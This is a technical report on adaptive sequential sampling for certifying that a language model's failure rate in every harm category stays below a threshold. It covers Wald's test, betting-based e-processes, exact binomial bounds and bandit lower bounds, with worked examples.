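# Adaptive sampling for certifying that every harm category's failure rate is below a threshold

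## The claim to be certified and the terms it needs

Testers usually measure a language model's safety by sending it prompts that invite harmful responses and counting how often it gives one. The result is normally an average over all the prompts. A stronger statement is that the failure rate is below a set limit in every category of harm, with a stated bound on the chance that this verdict is wrong. Adaptive sampling is a way to reach such a statement with fewer tests. The tester uses the results so far to choose which category to test next and when to stop. The mathematics comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which covers how to allocate samples among several random sources, called arms (here, the harm categories). It draws specifically on the branch called pure exploration, where the only aim is a correct final verdict.

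The AILuminate benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a practical example of harm categories. It divides harmful content into 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and defamation, and grades each system overall and on each hazard. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons.

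Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories and sets a limit of 1% failures per category. The model's true failure rate is 0.1% in eleven categories and 4% in the twelfth. On average, it fails 11 times across the first eleven categories and 40 times in the last, which is 51 failures in 12,000 prompts. The overall rate is 0.425%, less than half the limit, even though one category fails at four times the limit. If the first eleven categories never failed, the twelfth could fail almost 12% of the time and the overall rate would still be below 1%.

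### Failure rate, threshold and error level

K is the number of categories, here 12. The *failure rate* p_i of category i is the probability that a test drawn from that category's stated test distribution produces a response that counts as harmful. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines the failure probability of a trained agent in the same way. An experimenter draws a starting condition at random from a fixed distribution, runs the agent, and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the expected value of this record, averaged over the random starting condition and the randomness in the agent and its environment. For a language model, the starting condition is the prompt, and the remaining randomness comes from the model's random choice of words. A *judge*, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the response counts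 as a failure. AILuminate uses an ensemble of fine-tuned language models as its judge, and people rate a small share of the responses as a check.

A failure rate is defined for a particular test distribution, and changing that distribution can change the rate by orders of magnitude. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. With random starting positions, it took about 110,000 episodes to see a fall (the median over five agents). When a learned predictor of failure chose the starting positions, it took 33. Treating the second figure as a failure rate would give about 3% instead of about 0.001%. Adaptive sampling in the sense used here avoids this error because the tester adapts only the choice of category and still draws prompts within each category at random from the stated distribution.

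For the same reason, a certificate applies only to that distribution. AILuminate tests single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so a certificate built on its prompts would not cover long conversations. Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

The *threshold* θ is a fixed number that each failure rate must be below. Most AILuminate grades are instead defined relative to a reference system, so their limits change with the reference. For example, a system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference system. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

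The *error level* δ is the largest allowed probability of a wrong verdict. The bound must hold whatever the true failure rates are, and it covers the verdict as a whole. With δ = 0.05, a tester who ran the procedure many times on the model with the 4% category would wrongly certify it in at most 5% of the runs. This differs from the probability that a certified model is failing, which also depends on how many of the tested models are bad.

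### Sampling rule and stopping rule

*Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) divides a sequential procedure into a *sampling rule*, which picks the category to test next, a *stopping rule*, which determines when the evidence suffices, and a *decision rule*, which turns the evidence into a verdict. One possible sampling rule gives every category the same number of tests until all are resolved. An adaptive rule might instead pick the category that currently looks worst.

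Whether the verdict is valid depends mainly on the stopping rule. Kaufmann and colleagues give a simple one that compares each category separately with the threshold and keeps the error probability below δ whatever the sampling rule. A poor sampling rule therefore costs money, but it cannot raise the probability of a false certificate above δ.

A poor stopping rule can make a test reject a true hypothesis far more often than its stated error rate. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) gives the classic demonstration, using an ordinary significance test that rejects a true hypothesis at most about once in a thousand times when the sample size is fixed in advance. If an experimenter instead keeps sampling and stops as soon as the result is significant, the test will reject the same true hypothesis with probability 1, because random fluctuation eventually carries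 the total past the significance threshold. Robbins remarked that this can happen without any intent to cheat, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. A tester who checks a dashboard every hour and stops at the first good reading has the same problem unless the stopping rule allows for repeated looks.

### Three goals

"Is every category below the limit?" is easy to confuse with two neighbouring questions, and the answers differ in what they cost.

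The *all-pass certificate* is the single claim that p_i < θ for every category. Kaufmann and colleagues study how to test such a claim, and several of their motivating examples are certification problems, such as whether each machine in a batch has a guaranteed probability of producing a widget, or whether a student understands every subject in a range. Like much of the bandit literature, they work with means that should be high, and ask whether the lowest is above a threshold. A category with failure rate p has success rate 1 − p, so the lowest success rate is above 1 − θ exactly when the highest failure rate is below θ. From here on, this report states bandit results in terms of failure rates.

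A *full classification* gives a verdict of "below" or "above" for each of the K categories, all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the thresholding bandit problem. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, in which everyone above the mark passes, as opposed to a contest for the top few places. A correct classification always settles the all-pass question as well, while the reverse does not hold, and Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly call thresholding "strictly harder" than their own problem. In the example, a tester who only wants to know whether the model passes can stop once the evidence against the 4% category is strong enough. A full classification requires the tester to go on and resolve the other eleven. (A model that passes everywhere offers no such shortcut.)

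*Finding one failing category* means naming some category i and claiming that p_i > θ. A developer needs this to start repairs. This claim is slightly stronger than saying that the model fails, because evidence pooled over several suspicious categories can show that at least one of them is over the limit without showing which. Kaufmann and colleagues use such pooling to stop earlier on failing models.

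A search that finds no failing category does not certify that every category is below the threshold, because the search may have been too short or in the wrong place. One harmful response does not show that a category fails, either. It shows only that p_i is above zero, and a limit of 1% allows one failure in a hundred. Uesato and colleagues distinguish *failure search*, which ends at the first failure, from *risk estimation*, which estimates the failure probability. Much red-teaming, in which people or programs hunt for prompts that break a model, is failure search. Its results are useful to a developer, but they cannot be compared with θ without some way to correct for how the prompts were chosen.

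### Fixed confidence, fixed budget and inconclusive runs

Any of these problems can be set up in two ways. Under *fixed confidence*, the tester chooses the allowed error probability δ in advance and samples until the evidence is strong enough to meet it. The number of tests is random, and a good method keeps it small. Under *fixed budget*, the tester chooses the number of tests T in advance, and the error probability is whatever results. Locatelli and colleagues stress that the two settings are very different in general and that results for one do not carry over to the other.

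The difference between a fixed budget and fixed confidence matters in practice for certification. Locatelli and colleagues show that with a fixed budget of T samples, the lowest achievable probability of misclassifying any category falls roughly like exp(−T/H), up to constants, once T is large enough. Here H is the sum over categories of 1/(p_i − θ)², so it grows quickly as any failure rate p_i approaches the threshold θ. The tester doesn't know the p_i, and so cannot compute H beforehand to state an error probability on the certificate. With fixed confidence, the tester knows the error level from the start but not how many samples the test will need.

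A fixed-confidence run may need more tests than the budget allows, and that number isn't known in advance. The run can therefore end in a third way, *inconclusive*, when the tests run out before the stopping rule fires. The most likely cause is a category very close to the limit. A category with p_i = θ exactly belongs to neither hypothesis, and no amount of testing will settle it. One remedy is to declare a band around the threshold inside which either verdict is acceptable. Locatelli and colleagues define this band with a precision ε. With θ = 1% and ε = 0.2%, mistakes on categories between 0.8% and 1.2% do not count. A band changes the claim, though, since a category at 1.1% may now pass. Without a band, an unfinished run supports neither a pass nor a fail, and a tester who reports it as a pass no longer has the guarantee.

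### The information distance

How hard it is to tell a failure rate p from the threshold θ depends on the *information distance* between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that fails with probability p and one that fails with probability θ:

$$d(p,\theta) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{\theta} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\theta}.$$

The two terms have a concrete reading. After each test, the tester can ask how much better the rate p explains the outcome than the rate θ does, and record the logarithm of the ratio. Take p = 0.001 and θ = 0.01. A harmless response contributes ln(0.999/0.99), about +0.009. A failure contributes ln(0.001/0.01), about −2.3, so a single failure cancels roughly 250 harmless responses. Since failures occur once in a thousand tests, the average contribution per test is

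d(0.001, 0.01) ≈ 0.0067.

Evidence that this category is under the limit accumulates at that average rate. The number of tests needed is roughly the inverse of that rate, about 150, multiplied by a factor that grows as the error level gets stricter.

The distance shrinks fast near the threshold. At p = 0.009 it is about 0.00005, so each test provides roughly 130 times less information than at p = 0.001. The distance is also asymmetric, since d(0.01, 0.001) is about 0.014, twice d(0.001, 0.01). Swapping failures for successes leaves the distance unchanged, so translating between the two conventions is harmless.

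Much of the bandit literature, including the H of Locatelli and colleagues, uses the squared gap (p − θ)² instead of d(p, θ). This is a bad substitute for rare failures because it doesn't account for their low variance, which makes their rate easier to estimate. In the example above, the general inequality d(p, θ) ≥ 2(p − θ)² gives a lower bound of only 0.00016, so a sample size based on it would be about 40 times too large.

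### Where the methods come from

Factory inspectors have long tested whether a failure rate exceeds a limit. Robbins traces the first important departure from fixed sample sizes to the double-sampling plan of H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig, whose work appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal* from 1929. An inspector draws a first sample from a lot, accepts the lot if there are few defectives, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample only if the count falls in between. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended this idea to allow a decision after every trial. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) describes his work in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald set out the theory in a report of September 1943 and then in a journal article, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). He defines a sequential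 test as having a rule that determines, after each trial, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, thousands of wartime production facilities used the technique.

Wald's test samples from one population, so the only choice at each step is whether to continue. Robbins pointed out that most practical problems involve several populations, so someone must also choose which to sample next. His example was a player with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head. This became the bandit problem, which doesn't end in a verdict because the player only wants heads. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1959) studies problems that do end in one. A scientist uses tentative early results to design more informative experiments, and stops when the evidence is sufficient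 to announce a conclusion. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) restates the rule, which is to take the current best estimate of the truth and run the experiment that best separates it, in Kullback–Leibler information, from the competing hypothesis. The method is optimal in the limit as the cost per observation approaches zero. Chernoff acknowledged that it is coarse at moderate sample sizes, because it relies on an estimate from a few observations as much as on one from many. In simulations he cites, with error probabilities around 0.05, a rival method did better.

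Kaufmann and colleagues place their test, along with much recent work on pure exploration, in Chernoff's framework. The newer work lets the unknown rates take any value in a continuous range and requires tests to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below δ while using as few samples as possible. Bad early estimates from small samples are still a problem, so several later algorithms force some sampling of every arm. Kaufmann and colleagues object that this may be harmful in practice.

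## Testing one category

### Certifying with no failures

The simplest way to certify one category is to run a fixed number of tests and pass the category only if every response is harmless. Suppose the failure rate is exactly θ. Each test is then clean with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − θ)^n. A higher failure rate makes a clean run even less likely. The chance of passing a category at or above the limit is therefore at most δ whenever (1 − θ)^n ≤ δ, which rearranges to

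$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\theta)}.$$

At δ = 5%, this *zero-failure rule* requires 299 clean tests for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. For small limits the number is close to 3/θ, because ln 20 is about 3 and −ln(1 − θ) is about θ.

Uesato and colleagues give a rougher figure of at least 1/θ tests, using self-driving cars as their example. If one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the crash rate has to be below one per 100 million miles, and the manufacturer has to drive at least that far to show it. This is a bare minimum, because a system with a failure rate of exactly θ would still pass 1/θ tests without a failure about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

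The zero-failure rule keeps false certificates rare, but it also leaves many categories that are under the limit uncertified. With 299 tests and a limit of 1%, a category that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure and missing its certificate. For a category that fails 0.5% of the time, the chance is 78%.

### Allowing for failures

A tester who wants to tolerate a few failures can use the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*. After x failures in n tests, the bound is the failure rate U at which x or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

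$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=\delta.$$

The category passes if U is at most θ. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. With x = 0 the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = δ, which is the zero-failure rule. One failure in 299 tests raises U from just under 1% to about 1.6%, so the category no longer passes.

To allow one failure at θ = 1% and δ = 5%, the tester has to plan 473 tests from the start. Allowing two takes 628 tests, and allowing three takes 773. A category with a true failure rate of 0.1% is more likely to pass these larger plans. It passes the 299-test plan 74% of the time, the 473-test plan 92% of the time and the 628-test plan 97% of the time. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts per category, the exact bound stays below 1% with up to four failures.

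*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies one-sided 95% bounds of this kind to proposed changes in a coding agent, such as a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. Its rule, fixed in advance, approves a gate only if the upper bound on harm is at most 25% and the lower bound on task success is at least 37%. The rule approved a gate with an estimated harm rate of 15.8% and declined one at 27.9%. Live runs of the two gates led to the same decisions.

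The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses the number of tests before seeing any results. Suppose a tester plans 299 tests, sees a failure, and extends the run to 473 in the hope of passing with one. If there is a second failure, the tester extends again to 628, and then to 773. Each of these plans is valid on its own. But a category that fails at exactly 1% gets a new chance to pass at every extension:

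| Tests run so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the category has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

After three extensions, the false-pass probability is more than twice the stated error level. If the tester keeps extending the test until it passes, that probability eventually reaches 100%, for the same reason as in Robbins's example.

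### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem by tracking a different quantity. The tester names a rate r below the limit, which is the failure rate the category is hoped to have, and computes how much better r explains the results than θ does:

$$L_n=\left(\frac{r}{\theta}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-\theta}\right)^{n-x}.$$

L starts at 1, rises a little with each clean test and falls sharply with each failure. The tester certifies the category when L reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 5%, and gives up when L falls to β, the largest acceptable probability of failing to certify a category whose true failure rate is r. Zhao and colleagues prove that these two boundaries keep both error probabilities within their limits even if the tester checks L after every result.

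With θ = 1%, r = 0.1% and β = 5%, two failures within the first 179 tests bring L down to 0.05 or lower and end the run. This result shows that a failure rate of 1% fits the data much better than 0.1% does, but not that the category is over the limit, because a run on a category with a rate of 0.5% would often end the same way.

### The same test as a betting account

It is easier to see why Wald's test survives repeated looks if L is the balance of a betting account. The account opens with one dollar. Before each test, the tester bets that the response will be harmless, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is exactly θ. With θ = 1% and r = 0.1%, a clean test multiplies the balance by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. At a failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

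$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.1 = 1,$$

so the account neither gains nor loses on average. If the category fails more often than that, the bets are unfavourable. At a failure rate of 4%, the account loses an average of 2.7% per test.

*Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such an account can grow large. If the balance E starts at 1, never goes negative and never grows on average, then

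$$P\left(\text{E ever reaches }\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)\le\delta.$$

To see why, suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, plays these games and walks away on reaching 20 dollars. The games are at best fair, so the gambler's average final balance can't be more than one dollar. If the gambler reached 20 dollars more than one time in twenty, those wins alone would push the average above that. Likewise, if a category's failure rate is at or above the limit, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the tester looks or why the tester stops.

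A balance with this property is an *e-process*. Reaching 20 requires 332 clean tests. Each failure divides the balance by ten, and it takes about 254 further clean tests to make up the loss. The exact bound needs fewer tests for the same number of failures, but only for a tester who committed to that plan in advance:

| Failures seen | Exact bound, tests fixed in advance | Betting account, checked after every test |
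|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

If a category's true failure rate is 0.1%, the account reaches 20 after about 445 tests on average. This is the figure of about 150 from the discussion of information distance times ln(1/δ), which is about 3.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use such an account to certify pipelines made up of several AI agents. In terms of failures, their formula multiplies the balance after each test by

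$$1+\lambda(\theta-f),$$

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. They show that Wald's test is the special case in which λ has one fixed value, (θ − r)/(θ(1 − θ)). In the example this is about 0.91. The tester may also change λ during the run, provided that each bet depends only on earlier results.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on 8,000 simulated runs of 500 tests each, with the success rate set exactly at the limit of 80%, so every certificate in these runs was false. For each of six bet sizes, at most 4.71% of runs ended in a certificate, below the allowed 5%. They also say that a badly chosen bet can make certification take 28 times as long. But they took those times from the same simulated runs, so the figure doesn't show how long a safe system would need.

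The guarantee holds only if, in a category over the limit, the next test fails with probability at least θ whatever the earlier results were. Fresh random prompts and an unchanged model satisfy this condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme case that violates it, in which a single coin flip at the start decides whether every test succeeds or every test fails. The overall failure rate is 50%, but with the limit also set at 50%, the system gets a certificate half the time, because eight clean tests take the account past 20.

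### Choosing the bet

The largest bet the tester can make without risking a negative balance corresponds to r = 0, a claim that the category never fails. Each clean test then multiplies the balance by 1/0.99, so the balance reaches 20 after 299 clean tests, the same number as in the zero-failure rule. But the first failure reduces the balance to zero, where it stays. The zero-failure rule is therefore safe to check after every test as long as the first failure ends the attempt permanently. The tester in the earlier example broke the guarantee by continuing after a failure.

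Betting on 0.1% requires 33 more clean tests, but it keeps a failure from emptying the account. This bet is still too optimistic if the true failure rate is above about 0.39%. Failures then shrink the account faster than clean tests build it up, and the category will probably never be certified, even if its failure rate is under the limit. For a category at 0.5%, the best bet is 0.5%, and certification then takes about 1,940 tests on average. A poor bet wastes tests or prevents certification, but it never raises the chance of a false certificate above δ.

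A tester who doesn't know the true rate can divide the opening dollar among several bets and add up their balances. The total is still an e-process, because a sum of unfavourable bets is unfavourable. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that splitting the dollar loses little. An equal split between two bets leaves at least half the balance that the better bet alone would have produced. With half on 0.1% and half on 0.5%, the tester can certify after 387 clean tests, compared with 332 for the 0.1% bet alone. Spreading the dollar evenly over every rate from 0 to 1% raises the number to 449 but requires no guess.

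Showing that a category is over the limit works the same way with bets on a higher rate. If the tester bets on 4%, a failure multiplies the balance by 4 and a clean test by about 0.97. Three failures in the first 40 tests are enough to reach 20. If the category really fails 4% of the time, this takes somewhere between 116 and 169 tests on average. The tester can run this account alongside the one for passing and use the full δ for each, since for any true rate only one of the two verdicts can be wrong. (Testing many categories at once does call for a correction.)

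### Confidence sequences

A tester may want to report an upper bound on the failure rate along with the verdict. To get one, the tester can run a separate account for every possible limit c, betting that the failure rate is below c. At any moment, the upper bound is the smallest c whose account has reached 1/δ. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the account for the true rate reaches 1/δ, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this ever happening is at most δ. These bounds form a *confidence sequence*, meaning that they are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, while a Clopper–Pearson bound has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance.

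Much of the bandit literature uses a more compact form of the same idea. Write p̂ for the observed failure rate, x/n. Putting r = p̂ into Wald's formula and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln L_n = n\,d(\hat p,\theta).$$

So n·d(p̂, θ) is the logarithm of the balance that the tester would have now after betting on the observed rate from the start. Nobody could have placed that bet, because the observed rate is known only afterwards. The tester can, however, spread the opening dollar evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. After n tests, this account holds at least 1/(n + 1) of what the hindsight bet would have earned. The tester can therefore certify the category when p̂ is below θ and

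$$n\,d(\hat p,\theta)\ \ge\ \ln(1/\delta)+\ln(n+1).$$

The last term accounts for not knowing the right bet in advance. If p̂ is above θ, the same inequality supports concluding that the category fails.

This version is simple to state but inefficient in small samples. At a limit of 1%, it needs 984 clean tests because most of the opening dollar is bet on failure rates far above the limit. Better constructions reduce the extra term to a multiple of ln ln n, which grows very slowly. In all of these versions, the evidence after many tests grows at a rate of d(p, θ) per test, and the extra term becomes negligible by comparison.

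*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a confidence sequence to bound how often a model gives an invalid answer to one fixed prompt. The procedure labels the prompt feasible, infeasible or undecided, which correspond to a pass, a fail and an inconclusive run for a harm category. However, a category's failure rate averages over many prompts.

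### Which bound to use when failures are rare

Mohandas builds his sequence from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which covers averages of any quantity between 0 and 1. For a single sample size fixed in advance, the Hoeffding upper bound is

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the failure rate. It has to be large enough for a rate near 50%, where results vary most, so it is far too large for a rate near 1%. After one failure in 1,000 tests, the Hoeffding bound is 4.0%, while the exact bound is 0.47%.

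Zhou and Wang (2026) show in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* that, with no failures, the exact bound needs only about 2θ times as many tests as Hoeffding's for a limit of θ. Their worked example has 200 calibration results and a strict error level of 0.05%, because the method chooses among 200 cut-offs. For a limit of 10%, Hoeffding's bound needs about 380 clean results and the exact bound needs 73, so even a perfect detector could not pass under Hoeffding's bound with 200 results. In their simulation of 200 samples at a true rate of 10%, the average upper bounds were 18.7% for Hoeffding, 15.6% for a betting method and 14.3% for the exact bound.

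The difference is much larger at a limit of 1%. With δ = 5%, a perfect record has to be this long:

| Method | Clean tests needed | Can the tester check after every test? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | 299 | Only if the first failure ends the attempt |
| Betting on 0.1% | 332 | Yes |
| Bets spread over all rates below 1% | 449 | Yes |
| Hoeffding bound | 14,979 | No |
| Mohandas's confidence sequence | about 32,300 | Yes, at low failure rates |

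The last row is qualified because the formula has a flaw. Mohandas replaces ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's bound with ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) to account for repeated looks at the data. For failure rates near 50%, the new term grows slightly too slowly, and the bound will fail if the run goes on long enough. For rates near 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider bound than necessary, which more than compensates for the slow growth.

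Estimating the variance from the data can give a narrower bound than Hoeffding's when the results vary little, but it is dangerous when no failures have occurred, because the observed variance is then zero. The textbook interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to p̂, would give an upper bound of 0% after ten clean tests, even though a category that fails 4% of the time produces ten clean tests about two times in three. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same danger in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions are safe. An unsafe action can give identical results until a rare, harmful outcome occurs. The paper's algorithm therefore uses observed variance when it estimates rewards but not when it decides which actions are unsafe.

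Sound methods that use the variance add a term that stays positive when the variance is zero. In one common version, the *empirical Bernstein bound*, this term is 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), and certifying a limit of 1% takes 862 clean tests. Zhou and Wang instead use a betting method that sets the size of each bet from the variance seen so far, so a long clean run drives the bet up to its maximum of λ = 1. The first failure then multiplies the account for a 1% limit by 0.01. Recovering takes about 463 clean tests, almost twice as many as when the tester bets on a failure rate of 0.1%. The guarantee still holds because the method sets each bet before the result is known.

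For pass-or-fail results, the tester does not need to estimate the variance. The tester has to rule out a failure rate at the limit θ, where the variance is known to be θ(1 − θ). The exact bound and the information distance both use this known variance, so they remain safe when no failures have occurred.

### The fewest tests that can work

Zhao and colleagues give a lower limit on the average number of tests that any valid method needs for a single failure rate:

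$$\mathbb{E}[n]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,q^*)}.$$

Here kl(a, b) is the information distance d(a, b), q is the system's true rate of harm, and q* is the limit θ. α is the largest allowed probability of certifying a system above the limit, and corresponds to δ. β is the largest allowed probability of not certifying a system whose rate is q. The result assumes that the tests are independent and that α + β < 1.

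The proof compares a failure rate of q with one just above q*. Each test provides, on average, kl(q, q*) of information about which rate is the true one. The tester must certify with probability at least 1 − β at the first rate and at most α at the second, which requires at least kl(1 − β, α) of information from the tests. The average number of tests when the failure rate is q is therefore at least kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*).

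With q = 0.1%, q* = 1% and both error probabilities at 5%, the numerator is about 2.65 and the denominator about 0.0067, so no valid procedure can average fewer than 393 tests. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average for Wald's test when the tester bets on the true rate, and here that limit is 446. A tester who knows which rate to bet on therefore has little room to improve on Wald's test. If the tester wants to certify such a category every time (β = 0), the minimum rises to about 445, almost equal to the upper limit.

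The zero-failure rule can average fewer tests than this minimum because it has a higher β. If the tester stops at the first failure, the rule takes an average of 259 tests in a category with a 0.1% failure rate, but it fails to certify such a category 26% of the time. With β = 26%, the formula gives a minimum of about 248 tests, which is below the rule's average.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compare about 58 test sessions for Wald's test with 184 for a fixed sample, at an error level of 5%. Both numbers come from formulas, not measurements. The limit on the failure rate is 15%, and the 58 is an average that applies only when the true rate is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality requires the 184 sessions to estimate any rate to within 10 percentage points in either direction, which is harder than showing that a rate is below a limit. An exact fixed-size test of the same limit, with both error probabilities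 at 5%, needs a little over 90 sessions. Compared with that test, Wald's test saves somewhat under 40% of the sessions, not the two-thirds that the published figures suggest.

The saving is similar in the example with a limit of 1%. Of the fixed plans above, the smallest that certifies a category with a failure rate of 0.1% at least 95% of the time uses 628 tests. Wald's test uses at most 446 on average, about 30% fewer.

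## The fewest samples that can certify every category

With several categories, the minimum number of tests also depends on how the tester divides the tests among them and on what the tester wants to conclude.

Suppose a model is tested on 12 harm categories, each with a failure-rate limit of 1%. The model fails 0.1% of the time in ten categories, 0.5% in another and 0.8% in the last. Every category is under the limit, so the correct verdict is an all-pass certificate. The tester doesn't know these rates and accepts a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, either certifying a model that should fail or refusing one that should pass.

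### Ruling out one nearby model

A second, hypothetical model behaves exactly like the first, except that it fails just over 1% of the time in the last category. A valid procedure certifies the first model at least 95% of the time and the second at most 5% of the time, so it must distinguish them. Only tests in the last category help, because the two models fail equally often in the other eleven. Each test in the last category supplies d(0.008, 0.01) ≈ 0.00022 of evidence on average.

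As with a single category, a procedure that certifies one model with probability 95% and the other with probability 5% needs at least kl(0.95, 0.05) ≈ 2.65 nats of evidence on average. Gathering that much evidence takes about 12,200 tests in the last category alone.

Statisticians call this a change-of-measure argument, because it compares the probability of one event under two different probability laws. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a general version. Let p_i be the true failure rates, let q_i be the rates of some other model that calls for the opposite verdict, and let N_i be the number of tests the procedure spends on category i. Then

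$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[N_i]\,d(p_i,q_i)\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta),$$

where the averages on the left refer to the true model. The inequality holds for every sampling rule, including one that switches category after each result. A test in category i yields d(p_i, q_i) of evidence on average, whatever led the tester to choose that category. The right-hand side is 2.65 at δ = 5% and 4.50 at δ = 1%, and it approaches ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

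### Ruling out all of them at once

The tester has to exclude many models besides the second one above, such as one whose 0.5% category is over the limit or one with three categories over it. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, trace the technique of moving the rates until the correct answer changes to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. They add the requirement that the inequality hold for all such models at once, since the same set of tests has to exclude every one of them.

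Write w_i for the share of all tests that goes to category i, so that the shares add up to 1. If the procedure uses τ tests in total, each alternative model q requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\,\sum_i w_i\,d(p_i,q_i)\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta).$$

The most demanding alternative is the one that makes the sum smallest, because the tests do the least to exclude it. The tester's best response is to choose the shares that make this smallest sum as large as possible. This gives the general bound:

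$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\ \ge\ T^*\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta),\qquad \frac{1}{T^*}=\max_{w}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_i w_i\,d(p_i,q_i).$$

The minimum runs over all models q for which the correct verdict would be different. T\* is the number of tests needed, under the best possible split, to gather one unit of evidence against the model that is hardest to rule out. Tuynman and Degenne (2025) note in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* that a bound of this form applies to every fixed-confidence question about the arms that has a single correct answer. Only the set of alternatives changes from one question to the next.

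Kaufmann and colleagues work out T\* for the all-pass question, and the result takes two very different forms.

### When every category passes

If all the true rates are below θ, an alternative model needs only one category over the limit to change the verdict. The alternative that is hardest to exclude therefore moves a single category to just above θ and leaves the rest alone, since any further change would make it easier to detect. If it moves category i, the sum reduces to w_i d(p_i, θ). The tester has to guard against this in every category, so

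$$\frac{1}{T^*}=\max_w\ \min_i\ w_i\,d(p_i,\theta).$$

At the best split, the products w_i d(p_i, θ) are all equal. If one were larger than the rest, the tester could take some tests from that category and give them to the categories with the smallest product. Each share must therefore be proportional to 1/d(p_i, θ), and because the shares add up to 1,

$$w_i=\frac{1/d(p_i,\theta)}{\sum_j 1/d(p_j,\theta)},\qquad T^*=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{d(p_i,\theta)}.$$

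Garivier and Kaufmann say the aim of their sampling method is to equalise the probability of all possible wrong decisions. Here there are twelve possible wrong decisions, one for each category that might be over the limit without being detected. A category close to the limit gets more tests because each test gives less evidence about whether it is over the limit.

The table applies the formula to the example. The multiplier is ln(1/δ), about 3.00 at δ = 5%, because Wald's test certifies a category once the evidence reaches that amount. The strict minimum uses 2.65 instead, so it is about 12% lower.

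| Category | 1/d(p, θ) | Share of tests | Ideal number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten at 0.1% | 148 | 2.2% | 445 |
| One at 0.5% | 646 | 9.6% | 1,940 |
| One at 0.8% | 4,611 | 68.4% | 13,800 |
| All twelve | 6,742 | 100% | 20,200 |

Two thirds of the tests go to the one category with a 0.8% failure rate. Equal sampling would require giving all 12 categories the 13,800 tests that this one needs, or about 166,000 in total. For the ten safest categories, 445 tests each would be enough.

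Equal sampling needs 8.2 times as many samples as the ideal split in this example. In general, the ratio is K times the largest inverse distance, divided by the sum of all the inverse distances. It is 1 when every category is equally far from the limit, and it approaches K when a single category needs nearly all of the samples in the ideal split. A tester therefore saves the most when a few categories are close to the limit and the others are far below it.

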